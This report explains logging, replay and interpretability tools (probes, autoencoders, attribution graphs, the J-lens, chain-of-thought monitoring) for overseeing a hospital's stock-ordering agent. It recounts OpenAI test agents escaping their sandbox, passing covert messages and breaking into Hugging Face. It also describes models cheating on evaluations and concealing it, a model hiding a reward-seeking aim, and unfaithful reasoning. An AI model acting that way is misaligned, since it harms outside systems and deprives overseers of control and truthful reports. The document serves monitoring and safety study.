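| Activations for 1% of steps, chosen at random | 1.3 TB | 236 TB |
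| Activations for 50 tokens at each of 2,000 stock readings | 131 GB | 24 TB |

At $20 per terabyte a month, storing 180 days of the text would cost less than $2 a month. Storing the full set of activations would cost about $470,000 a month, which no hospital would pay for one agent that reorders medicines.

Random sampling takes little storage and is useful for estimating how the model usually behaves, but it has only a 1% chance of catching the day's one harmful step, so it is useless for investigating a particular mistake. Saving activations only at stock readings takes a tenth as much storage and would have caught the blood-thinner error, but only because the hospital already suspects that things go wrong at stock readings.

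Another option is to keep everything for a short time. Temel calculates that a robot making ten decisions a second, at 2 to 5 KB each, would produce 1.7 to 4.2 GB a day, and that 100,000 such robots would fill more than 30 PB in six months. He proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours, then complete records for flagged decisions and summaries for the rest, and finally a compressed archive. But nothing flagged the ordering agent's misreading on the day, so only a summary would have been left by the time the ward ran out. Full detail has to be kept for longer than a mistake takes to be noticed, which for a ward's stock might be two weeks. For that long, the hospital can afford to store full text, and activations at selected points, but not all 131 TB a day.

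### Recomputing instead of storing

An investigator can in principle recompute a model's activations from its weights and input. The recorded text of one 50-step task takes up about 0.4 MB, compared with 131 GB for its activations. The investigator can either give the model the original input and let it generate the text again, or feed it the recorded text and read off the activations as it processes each token. The second method is much more robust because the model can't generate a different answer.

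Running the model again often fails to reproduce the original run, even at "temperature 0", where the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps only three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it first added the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total would round to 101. A model computes vast numbers of such sums, and the hardware changes the order of addition to suit the workload.

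Servers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up each sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. The company asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

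The effect can change a model's actions as well as its wording. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) varied the other requests in a batch and found that the output for the request under study matched in only 52.59% of comparisons. In a separate test of 188 requests that required the model to call a software function, two produced a different call. If the ordering agent's steps changed at that rate, rerunning a 50-step task would have about a 41% chance of producing at least one different tool call. Two changes are too few for a firm estimate, but even a much lower rate would make reruns poor evidence of what the agent originally did.

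Outputs can also vary when a request is not batched with others. Qi and colleagues ran a single request repeatedly, on its own, on one type of chip and got different texts until they disabled one software component. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another token ahead of it.

A changed model is a more basic problem. If the supplier has updated or withdrawn the version that made the mistake, nobody can recompute its activations, so the contract should require the supplier to keep every version for as long as the hospital keeps the log. Tool results change too. The stock database would give a different figure today, so the replay has to use the recorded "40", and the gateway must stop the replayed agent from placing real orders.

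### What exact replay costs

Since 2025, engineers have largely solved the batch problem for fixed set-ups. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the routines that run on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on those kernels and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35% (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). They still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be greater on larger systems. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server could produce per second. The whole batch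 slows down even if only one customer needs exact replay. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request cut the throughput of its batch by 56%.

Later methods keep the fast kernels and control the conditions in which they run. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then checks it against a reproducible calculation and redoes any part that differs, so most of the extra work falls on the requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. Their method suits busy servers but becomes slow when most of the batch is padding. They give a mathematical proof that it works, but tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with up to 8 output tokens each.

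Qi and colleagues keep the shape of the calculation fixed for the customer's request and let the other requests vary within that shape. On vLLM, another common program for running models, this increased response time by an average of 5.4% to 6.9%, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. The overhead rose to 43.5% for one group of code-editing requests in a different software set-up. The team tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the ordering agent's 70 billion, and did not test "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

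*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", and these results support that claim within limits. Both Zhao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues restrict their guarantees to the same hardware, software and division of work between chips. To repeat a run exactly after six months, the supplier would have to preserve the whole set-up as well as the weights. The supplier must also have had the reproducible mode on during the original run, since switching it on later can't recover the conditions of an ordinary batch. *Vosti* (2026), which describes a way to formally verify such systems, reports that vLLM, SGLang and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have added related modes to their production software, but *LLM-42* found in January 2026 that few suppliers used the mode for everyday customers.

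For most investigations, the hospital doesn't need exact replay. Feeding the recorded text through the same model gives activations very close to the originals, which is good enough for a developer looking for the point where "40" became "400 vials". Exact replay is worthwhile when the parties don't trust each other. If the hospital suspects that the supplier has tampered with a run or used a different model, an exact match is strong evidence that it didn't, while a near match could still be disputed.

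### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete and permanent record conflicts with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives health data extra protection and, in some circumstances, lets people have their data erased. An agent that orders stock needs little personal data, but its log will contain some, for example when a ward orders a rare drug for a named patient. The log also records which pharmacist approved each order and how long the approval took, which the hospital could easily misuse to monitor its staff.

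The gateway is the best place to deal with this. It can replace a patient's name with a code before writing the entry and keep the list that links codes to names elsewhere, with stricter access. The coded data still counts as personal data under the GDPR as long as someone can link it back to a patient, so the hospital must limit how long it keeps the log. Where the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, that minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

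Erasure is difficult with a hash chain because deleting an entry breaks the chain. A common solution is to encrypt each patient's details with a separate key and calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted text. To erase the details, the hospital destroys every copy of the key. The chain remains intact, but nobody can read that part of the entry. The hospital's lawyers would have to confirm that this counts as erasure. Saved activations need the same protection as text, since someone who has them may be able to reconstruct what the model was reading.

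Limiting who reads the log also helps. OpenAI has a model monitor its internal coding agents' full conversations, including their chains of thought and tool results. According to IT Brief UK, people see only the interactions that look problematic. This reduces human intrusion but not the amount of data stored, and it depends on the monitor flagging the right interactions.

Suppliers have their own reasons to keep the record secret, since it may reveal their hidden instructions to the model, its raw chain of thought and, if it includes activations, information that could help a competitor copy the model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports a proposal from researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit, for dealing with conflicts between secrecy and transparency at AI companies. The public would get redacted or aggregated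 indicators, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the complete data. A hospital contract could follow the same pattern. The supplier would store activations under its own control, send the auditor their fingerprints, and open the files to the auditor after an incident. The hospital would have to trust the auditor's reading of the files, but the supplier could not alter them unnoticed.

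### Coverage in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows that a high figure for monitoring coverage can be misleading if it applies to only one kind of work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviews it about 30 minutes later. IT Brief UK says that the rest was mainly in custom or local set-ups. But the hacking tests were research workloads, which that figure doesn't cover, and OpenAI acknowledges that its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding.

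The research systems did have ordinary security monitoring and left extensive records. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs the events from them, often to the minute:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to an internal software library, which they later use as a message board |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access |
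| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads responders to find that agents have gained administrator access to the library |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
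| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |

OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, 55 days after its own staff had first noticed the message board, and 91 days after the first file. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More storage would not have fixed this, since the leaders responsible for incident response, according to OpenAI's report, did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents in early July.

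The records were good enough for outsiders to study afterwards. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces part of a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, mostly studying events between 7 and 13 July. People without such access may learn of incidents much later. Winter (2026) wrote in *Suspicious Minds* in November that independent researchers had only recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software service.

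OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since expanded would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion, but it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

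## Reading a model's internal state while it runs

The log of the blood-thinner task shows that the agent's model turned a database reply of 40 into 400 vials, but the only direct evidence of how it did so is in the activations. These are unlabelled numbers, so someone has to work out what they represent before using them as evidence.

### Why the numbers have no labels

A model's neurons, the units that compute many of its intermediate numbers, often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. This makes the numbers harder to interpret than if each stood for a single concept, such as boxes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives one likely reason as superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many of them.

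A toy model with only two numbers per token could represent three concepts this way. For example, "vial" could be (1, 0), "box" (−0.5, 0.87) and "urgent" (−0.5, −0.87). A first number of −0.5 fits both "box" and "urgent", so the second number is needed to tell them apart. If all three concepts are present at once, the pairs add up to (0, 0), the same result as if none were present. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at a time.

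Anyone who has the list of pairs can decode the toy model. For a real model, researchers have to discover the list, and no complete list exists for any large language model. The largest that Ameisen and colleagues built, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million entries and is still incomplete. They call what it fails to capture "dark matter".

### Probes

A probe needs no dictionary because it looks for one property that its developer has chosen in advance. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

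*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are one layer's activations for one token, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. With activations of 0.4, −0.6 and 1.0, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the total is 0.9 and the score is 0.71.

To train a probe for the hospital, the supplier would run the agent on several thousand stock readings whose correct pack sizes are known, save the activations at each reading, and label each reading right or wrong. A standard program would then adjust the probe's weights until wrong readings score high and right ones score low. Because the agent rarely misreads a figure, the supplier would have to provoke most of the errors, for example by deleting units from the database's replies.

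The probe adds very little computation to running the model. At a width of 8,192, it performs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token, or about 16,000 operations. The model itself performs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. Running one probe on all 100 million of the agent's daily tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating 12 tokens. A probe on layer 76 can finish before the model has chosen its next token, so the five seconds that the probe clause allows for holding a task is more than enough.

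#### Flagging invented facts

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested whether probes can detect when a model invents names, dates or citations, a common failure. They had models write long factual answers, then had a second model with web search mark whether each name, date or other specific item was supported. They trained probes on about 25,000 labelled answers. One version was purely linear, while the other added "adapters", small trainable additions to the model's own layers, which improve detection but can slightly change what the model writes.

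The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with as many parameters as the ordering agent's model. The first three columns of figures give the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The comparison methods estimate the model's uncertainty from its word probabilities or from how much its answers vary when it repeats the task.

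| Test material | Best of three uncertainty measures | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors the adapter probe caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers, not used in training | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems, not used in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

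The probes did better than the older methods on all four tests, and the medical result is encouraging because the probes had not trained on that material. But the hospital's probe clause allows 1% false alarms, and a 10% rate would flag about 200 of the agent's 2,000 daily stock readings. At five minutes a shelf, nurses would spend nearly 17 hours a day counting. Going by the results for long answers, the probes would still miss more than a quarter of the errors. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. When they had the software stop an answer as soon as the score crossed a threshold, they could not meaningfully reduce invented facts without losing about half of the correct answers.

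Their figures also depend on imperfect labels. A human checker agreed with the labelling model on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling model found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

A probe for invented facts might also have missed the misreading of 40. The ward, the drug and the number were all real, but the model related the number to a unit incorrectly. Obeso and colleagues list such relational errors as a main limit of their method, though the result on mathematics suggests that the probes also pick up some broader sign of a wrong answer.

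#### Screening requests in production

The best evidence that probes can work at scale comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the findings informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets and don't measure how the deployed probes perform.

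The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on material that differed from the training data, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares a basic linear probe, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier. "Jailbreaks" are known wording tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request.

| Error | Basic linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
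|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

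The basic probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averages its score over the whole prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score +5 and 899,900 harmless ones each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Using the maximum can cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more chances for a stray high score. One of the variants caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts.

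The ordering agent has a mild form of this problem. It writes 100,000 tokens over a 50-step task, so a probe trained on short test tasks could become less reliable as the task goes on if its scores are averaged over the whole history. Reading the score only at tokens where the agent handles a stock figure avoids this dilution. Late in a long task, though, the activations at those tokens may still differ from the ones the probe was trained on.

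The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two. They accepted the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining requests, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. In the hospital, this method would have a second model recheck about 160 stock readings a day.

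The researchers chose the thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. That makes sense for a service where almost all requests are harmless. A hospital that considered failing to catch a misreading worse than doing an unnecessary shelf count would choose a lower threshold, leading to fewer missed misreadings but more false alarms.

#### What a probe can miss

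A probe detects only the property its developer trained it to detect. The hospital's probe for guessed pack sizes would give no warning if the agent ordered the right quantity of the wrong drug.

A probe can detect the property it was built for only if the model's activations carry some trace of that property. If the model has treated "boxes of ten" as a settled fact from the start, its activations may contain no sign of guessing, in which case the probe will score the misreading as normal. The pack size on one ward is also a local fact that the model may not have, and a probe cannot recover missing information from the model's internal state.

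A probe can also detect something that the model encodes but doesn't use. Its scores may correlate well with errors in testing, but that correlation can break when conditions change. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of linear probes to their simplicity and proposes small neural networks instead, which it argues capture patterns that a weighted sum cannot. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe also includes a small neural network, yet it still missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories.

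One partial remedy is to flag inputs that differ from anything in the training data. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes such a detector as a first layer, with a second layer that shows a human operator enough of the agent's internal workings to judge whether it is handling the input correctly. The framework is a concept that they have not tested on a working agent. At the hospital, the detector could at least mark the probe readings that nobody should trust, such as those from a ward that has just moved to a new database.

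The probe also has to run where the activations are, and a supplier may refuse access to them. Obeso and colleagues found a possible way around this. They fed one model's text through a second model and read the second model's activations, and the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The hospital could do the same with an open model on its own machines, though it would have to pay for the extra computing. But this would assess only the agent's text, not its internal state. The result also suggests that these probes mostly detect general signs of a dubious fact and reveal little that is private to the model that wrote the text.

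### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to build the missing dictionary. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the activations from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *f* is the list of features, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt version of the activations *h*. The two *W*s are tables of weights and the two *b*s are constants. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for using many features:

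‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

A higher λ produces shorter lists, which are easier to read but rebuild the activations less accurately. For the toy model with two numbers, a successful autoencoder would learn three features. The input (−0.5, 0.87) would activate the second.

A person or another AI model has to label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, and a plausible label can be wrong. Suppose a feature is active on "box of ten", "carton of ten" and "strip of ten". Someone might label it "packaging" when it responds to the number. On a hospital dashboard, an active "packaging" feature would look reassuring just as the agent was multiplying by ten. Ameisen and colleagues say that human interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features activate.

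The dictionary is also incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues tested a relative of the autoencoder, the cross-layer transcoder, which can replace part of each layer by imitating what that part computes. When they put one with 10 million features into an 18-layer model, the altered model ranked the same next token first as the original in 50% of cases. They deliberately made the test hard by leaving out tokens that the original model predicted easily. Still, an explanation built from those features describes a model that often behaves differently from the one in use.

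Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can reveal features nobody thought to look for. This helps live monitoring less than it seems to, because an operator can set an alarm on a feature only after someone has found it, labelled it and checked the label.

### Attribution graphs

Features show what is present in a model at a given moment. An attribution graph estimates which features caused which others, from the input to one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph from the transcoder's features. Each arrow's strength is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the weight that connects it to the feature at its end.

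One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from the word, through features for saying its first letter, to the output. For the blood-thinner order, a good graph might show a "box of ten" feature feeding into "400", so a developer would know what to fix.

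The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software can typically remove nine-tenths of the features while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, but the smaller graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the smaller graph for a prompt of tens of words.

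Each graph takes three hours of work, so producing one for each of the ordering agent's 50,000 daily steps would take 150,000 hours a day, or nearly 19,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Each graph would explain only one of the 2,000 tokens the agent writes in a step. A probe reads every token using less compute than the agent needs to write one more sentence.

The analysis often fails as well. The Anthropic team that developed the graphs got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those accounts cover only part of the computation. The graphs leave out how the model selects which earlier tokens to use. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature on the text after "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The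 team has since extended the method to cover part of this step.

In other cases, the dictionary lacks the features needed to explain what the model did. Ameisen and colleagues mark whatever the features fail to reproduce as "error nodes", which affect later features but have no explanation of their own. When the model refused a garbled request to write malware, almost everything on the garbled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

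A graph describes the substitute model, so it has to be checked against the real one. Ameisen and colleagues did this by changing a feature in both and comparing the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis for a developer to test after an incident. Anthropic (2025) has released free software that draws the graphs for popular open models, so a hospital running such a model could commission the analysis without the developer's help.

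### Turning activations into words

Several newer methods translate activations directly into text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces one called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It identifies which words the model would become more likely to output, now or later, if a given layer's activations changed slightly.

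The researchers measured that effect at each layer, averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and stored it as a table of numbers, *J*. For any later activation *h* from the same layer, the software computes

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* is the table the model already uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The output ranks the model's whole vocabulary, and people read the top few words.

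In one demonstration close to the hospital's concerns, a user wrote that they had taken a dose of Tylenol and that their pain was gone. The lens showed words that had not yet appeared in any output. At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, it showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what these readings show, which a linear probe on its own does not establish. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped the lens direction for its choice with the direction for another item. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split other representations of the same concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part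 worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest worked in only 5%, even though the rest made up about 93% of the representation.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part of a model's internal state to the small share of brain activity that a person can describe. The lens can't show the whole internal state because much of the model's processing takes place outside the lens directions. In the median case, only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed the leading directions, the model could no longer solve problems that required several unwritten reasoning steps, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

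A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense even though "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked the model about the tense. If the ordering agent converts units as automatically as it handles grammar, "boxes" might never appear either.

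Even a word that appears can be ambiguous. The lens gives an unordered collection of concepts, each named by a single token. At the stock reading it might show "vials", "boxes" and "ten" without showing which of them the model had attached to the 40. The readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they predict the next word. The researchers could not interpret some of the readings in between.

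Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model, which is a useful start but does not independently measure error rates.

Other methods produce whole sentences. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations, and a third trains a model to describe an activation well enough that a partner model can rebuild it from the description. *Verbalizable Representations* notes that these methods can express relations that a list of words cannot, such as "40 counted as boxes". They also need much more computation and are more likely to confabulate. A pharmacist would find such a sentence much easier to read than a probe score, but would have no way to tell whether it was true.

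### A complete account or a few named properties

None of these methods comes close to meeting the Humanity Accord's demand for "real state, not summaries". People disagree about whether that matters for safety. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) doubt anyone can credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. On this view, a list of probes will always have gaps, and an unforeseen failure or a hidden aim would be in those gaps.

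The reply is that safety may require monitoring only a few named properties. Nurses check a patient's pulse, blood pressure and oxygen and act on the readings many times a day, without a complete account of the body. Orgad and colleagues also support part of this argument, since they want researchers to judge work on model internals by the decisions it makes possible. The Gemini probes do well by that test because they give an operator grounds to block a request, even though they don't explain how Gemini works.

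Probes are less proven than vital signs, however. Doctors have decades of evidence about which readings precede which emergencies, but nobody has comparable evidence for a model's activations. Adding more probes takes almost no extra computing, but it also adds false alarms, so it isn't an easy way to make up for the missing evidence. If the hospital ran 100 independent probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one would go off on 63% of correct readings, causing about 1,270 false alarms a day.

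Which side is right depends on what an operator wants to claim. One well-tested signal may be enough to show that the agent checks the unit before it orders. But no fixed list of properties can establish that the agent has no hidden aims, because that claim covers everything the model might do.

The J-lens falls in between because its vocabulary is open. Researchers trained a model to satisfy a flawed scoring system and hide that it was doing so. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in this model even on prompts as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the comparison model. However, the researchers knew which words to count because they knew the hidden aim. An operator who didn't know it would have to read 500,000 words per step, assuming the top ten words at 25 layers for each of 2,000 tokens.

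### What an operator can read live today

The estimates below are for the ordering agent's model. They count two operations per weight and assume a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

| Reading | Extra operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 16,000 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 linear probes | 16 million | 0.01% |
| J-lens, 100 chosen words at one layer | 1.6 million | 0.001% |
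| J-lens, all words at 25 layers | 56 billion | 40% |
| Autoencoder with 1 million features, one layer | 16 billion | 12% |
| The same at all 80 layers | 1.3 trillion | 940% |

Probes are the only one of these methods that a major developer reports using in production to screen incoming requests. Monitoring a few J-lens words would be just as practical, and running an autoencoder at a single layer takes a manageable amount of compute, but an operator would first have to measure how often alarms from these two methods are right. Attribution graphs and sentence-writing methods are for examining a step afterwards, if someone has saved its activations or can recompute them.

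The supplier could compute the probe's scores on its own servers and send the hospital a few bytes per stock reading, instead of the 2.6 GB of activations that each step produces. The gateway could then log those scores. The probe's weights fit one version of one model, so the supplier would have to retrain and retest the probe after every model update.

Before signing the probe clause, the hospital could run the score silently for a few weeks while the agent worked as usual. Natural errors, at about one a day, would take too long to collect, so the supplier would have to plant some. If the probe caught 80 of 100 planted misreadings, its true detection rate could still be from about 71% to 87%, and planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones.

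## Tracing how a decision was reached

For every decision an agent makes, the gateway can record in full what the agent read, which tools it called and what it changed. But a trace contains only indirect evidence of what made the model choose that action over another, mostly in the model's written reasoning.

### A missed order, step by step

When Ward 7 runs out of its blood thinner, an investigator opens the trace of the task that should have reordered it. Six of the 50 steps are relevant to the mistake. Their contents are further assumptions, except for the database's reply of 40.

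| Step | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agent opens the wholesaler's catalogue, which lists the drug in boxes of ten |
| 12 | It opens the ward's file, where a clerk has noted: "Ward 7 is usually overstocked" |
| 13 | It looks up the ward's use (13 vials a day) and its reorder level (100 vials) |
| 14 | It queries the stock database, which returns "40" with no unit |
| 15 | It writes: "40 boxes in stock. The catalogue lists boxes of ten, so that is 400 vials, about a month's supply." |
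| 16 | It marks the drug as sufficiently stocked and places no order |

The trace shows that the database left out the unit, so the hospital knows one thing to repair. It also shows that no order was cancelled or lost on its way to the wholesaler. The agent's arithmetic is correct, and 400 vials would have been well above the reorder level. The mistake therefore arose between the reply at step 14 and the sentence at step 15.

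It is still unclear why the model took 40 to mean boxes. The catalogue may have suggested it, or the clerk's note may have made a large stock seem plausible. Training may also have led the model to assume boxes whenever a figure has no unit, in which case it would have made the same mistake without either document. The order of the entries can't show which explanation is correct, because the model had both documents in its input when it wrote the sentence.

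The hospital needs to know what caused the mistake to choose a fix. If the note caused it, keeping staff comments out of the agent's input would help. If the model generally treats quantities without units as boxes, every ward whose database omits units is at risk. The sentence at step 15 mentions only the catalogue, so the investigator has to decide how much to trust it.

### Why written reasoning is the most readable evidence

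A chain of thought is already in words, so people can read it without labeling it first. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such text as "pre-interpreted", unlike the output of other probing methods. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect the text to reveal something about how the model reached its decision.

Hard tasks may require a model to write out its working. While the model calculates a token, information moves only upwards through its layers. To bring a result from a high layer back to the bottom, the model must write it as text and read it again. Suppose each of the 80 layers in the ordering agent's model could perform one step of a calculation. To solve a problem with 200 steps, each depending on the last, the model would then have to write out intermediate results at least twice.

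This argument shows that some of the working must be in the text, but not that people can understand that working or that it includes the part an investigator needs. Models do mostly use words in their ordinary sense, which the paper attributes to their learning from human writing.

The other reason is that models tend to write down what they intend even when they don't need to. The paper's examples include a model that wrote "Let's hack" and an agent that wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. A model can easily multiply 40 by ten without writing out the calculation, so the ordering agent probably wrote its sentence at step 15 only because of this tendency.

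*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested both reasons on eleven models. The researchers gave each model a coded clue to the answer, so that it had to do some computation to use the clue. They used five kinds of code, including long multiplication and logic puzzles, and added versions of increasing difficulty. Unless told to conceal their reasoning, the models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. The models varied in how much they needed the text. Most could solve the logic puzzles without writing out any steps, but two of them still relied heavily on written steps.

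According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studied the Hugging Face intrusion, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts.

However, models do not write down their reasoning consistently. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated at least once. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, the models identified their own wrongdoing less than half the time. An investigator should therefore give more weight to what the ordering agent wrote at step 15 than to any explanation it gives after the ward has run out.

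### Experiments on faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* cites 2023 work by Turpin and others suggesting that models often give false reasons for their answers.

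In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they use to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answers instead of mentioning the hints.

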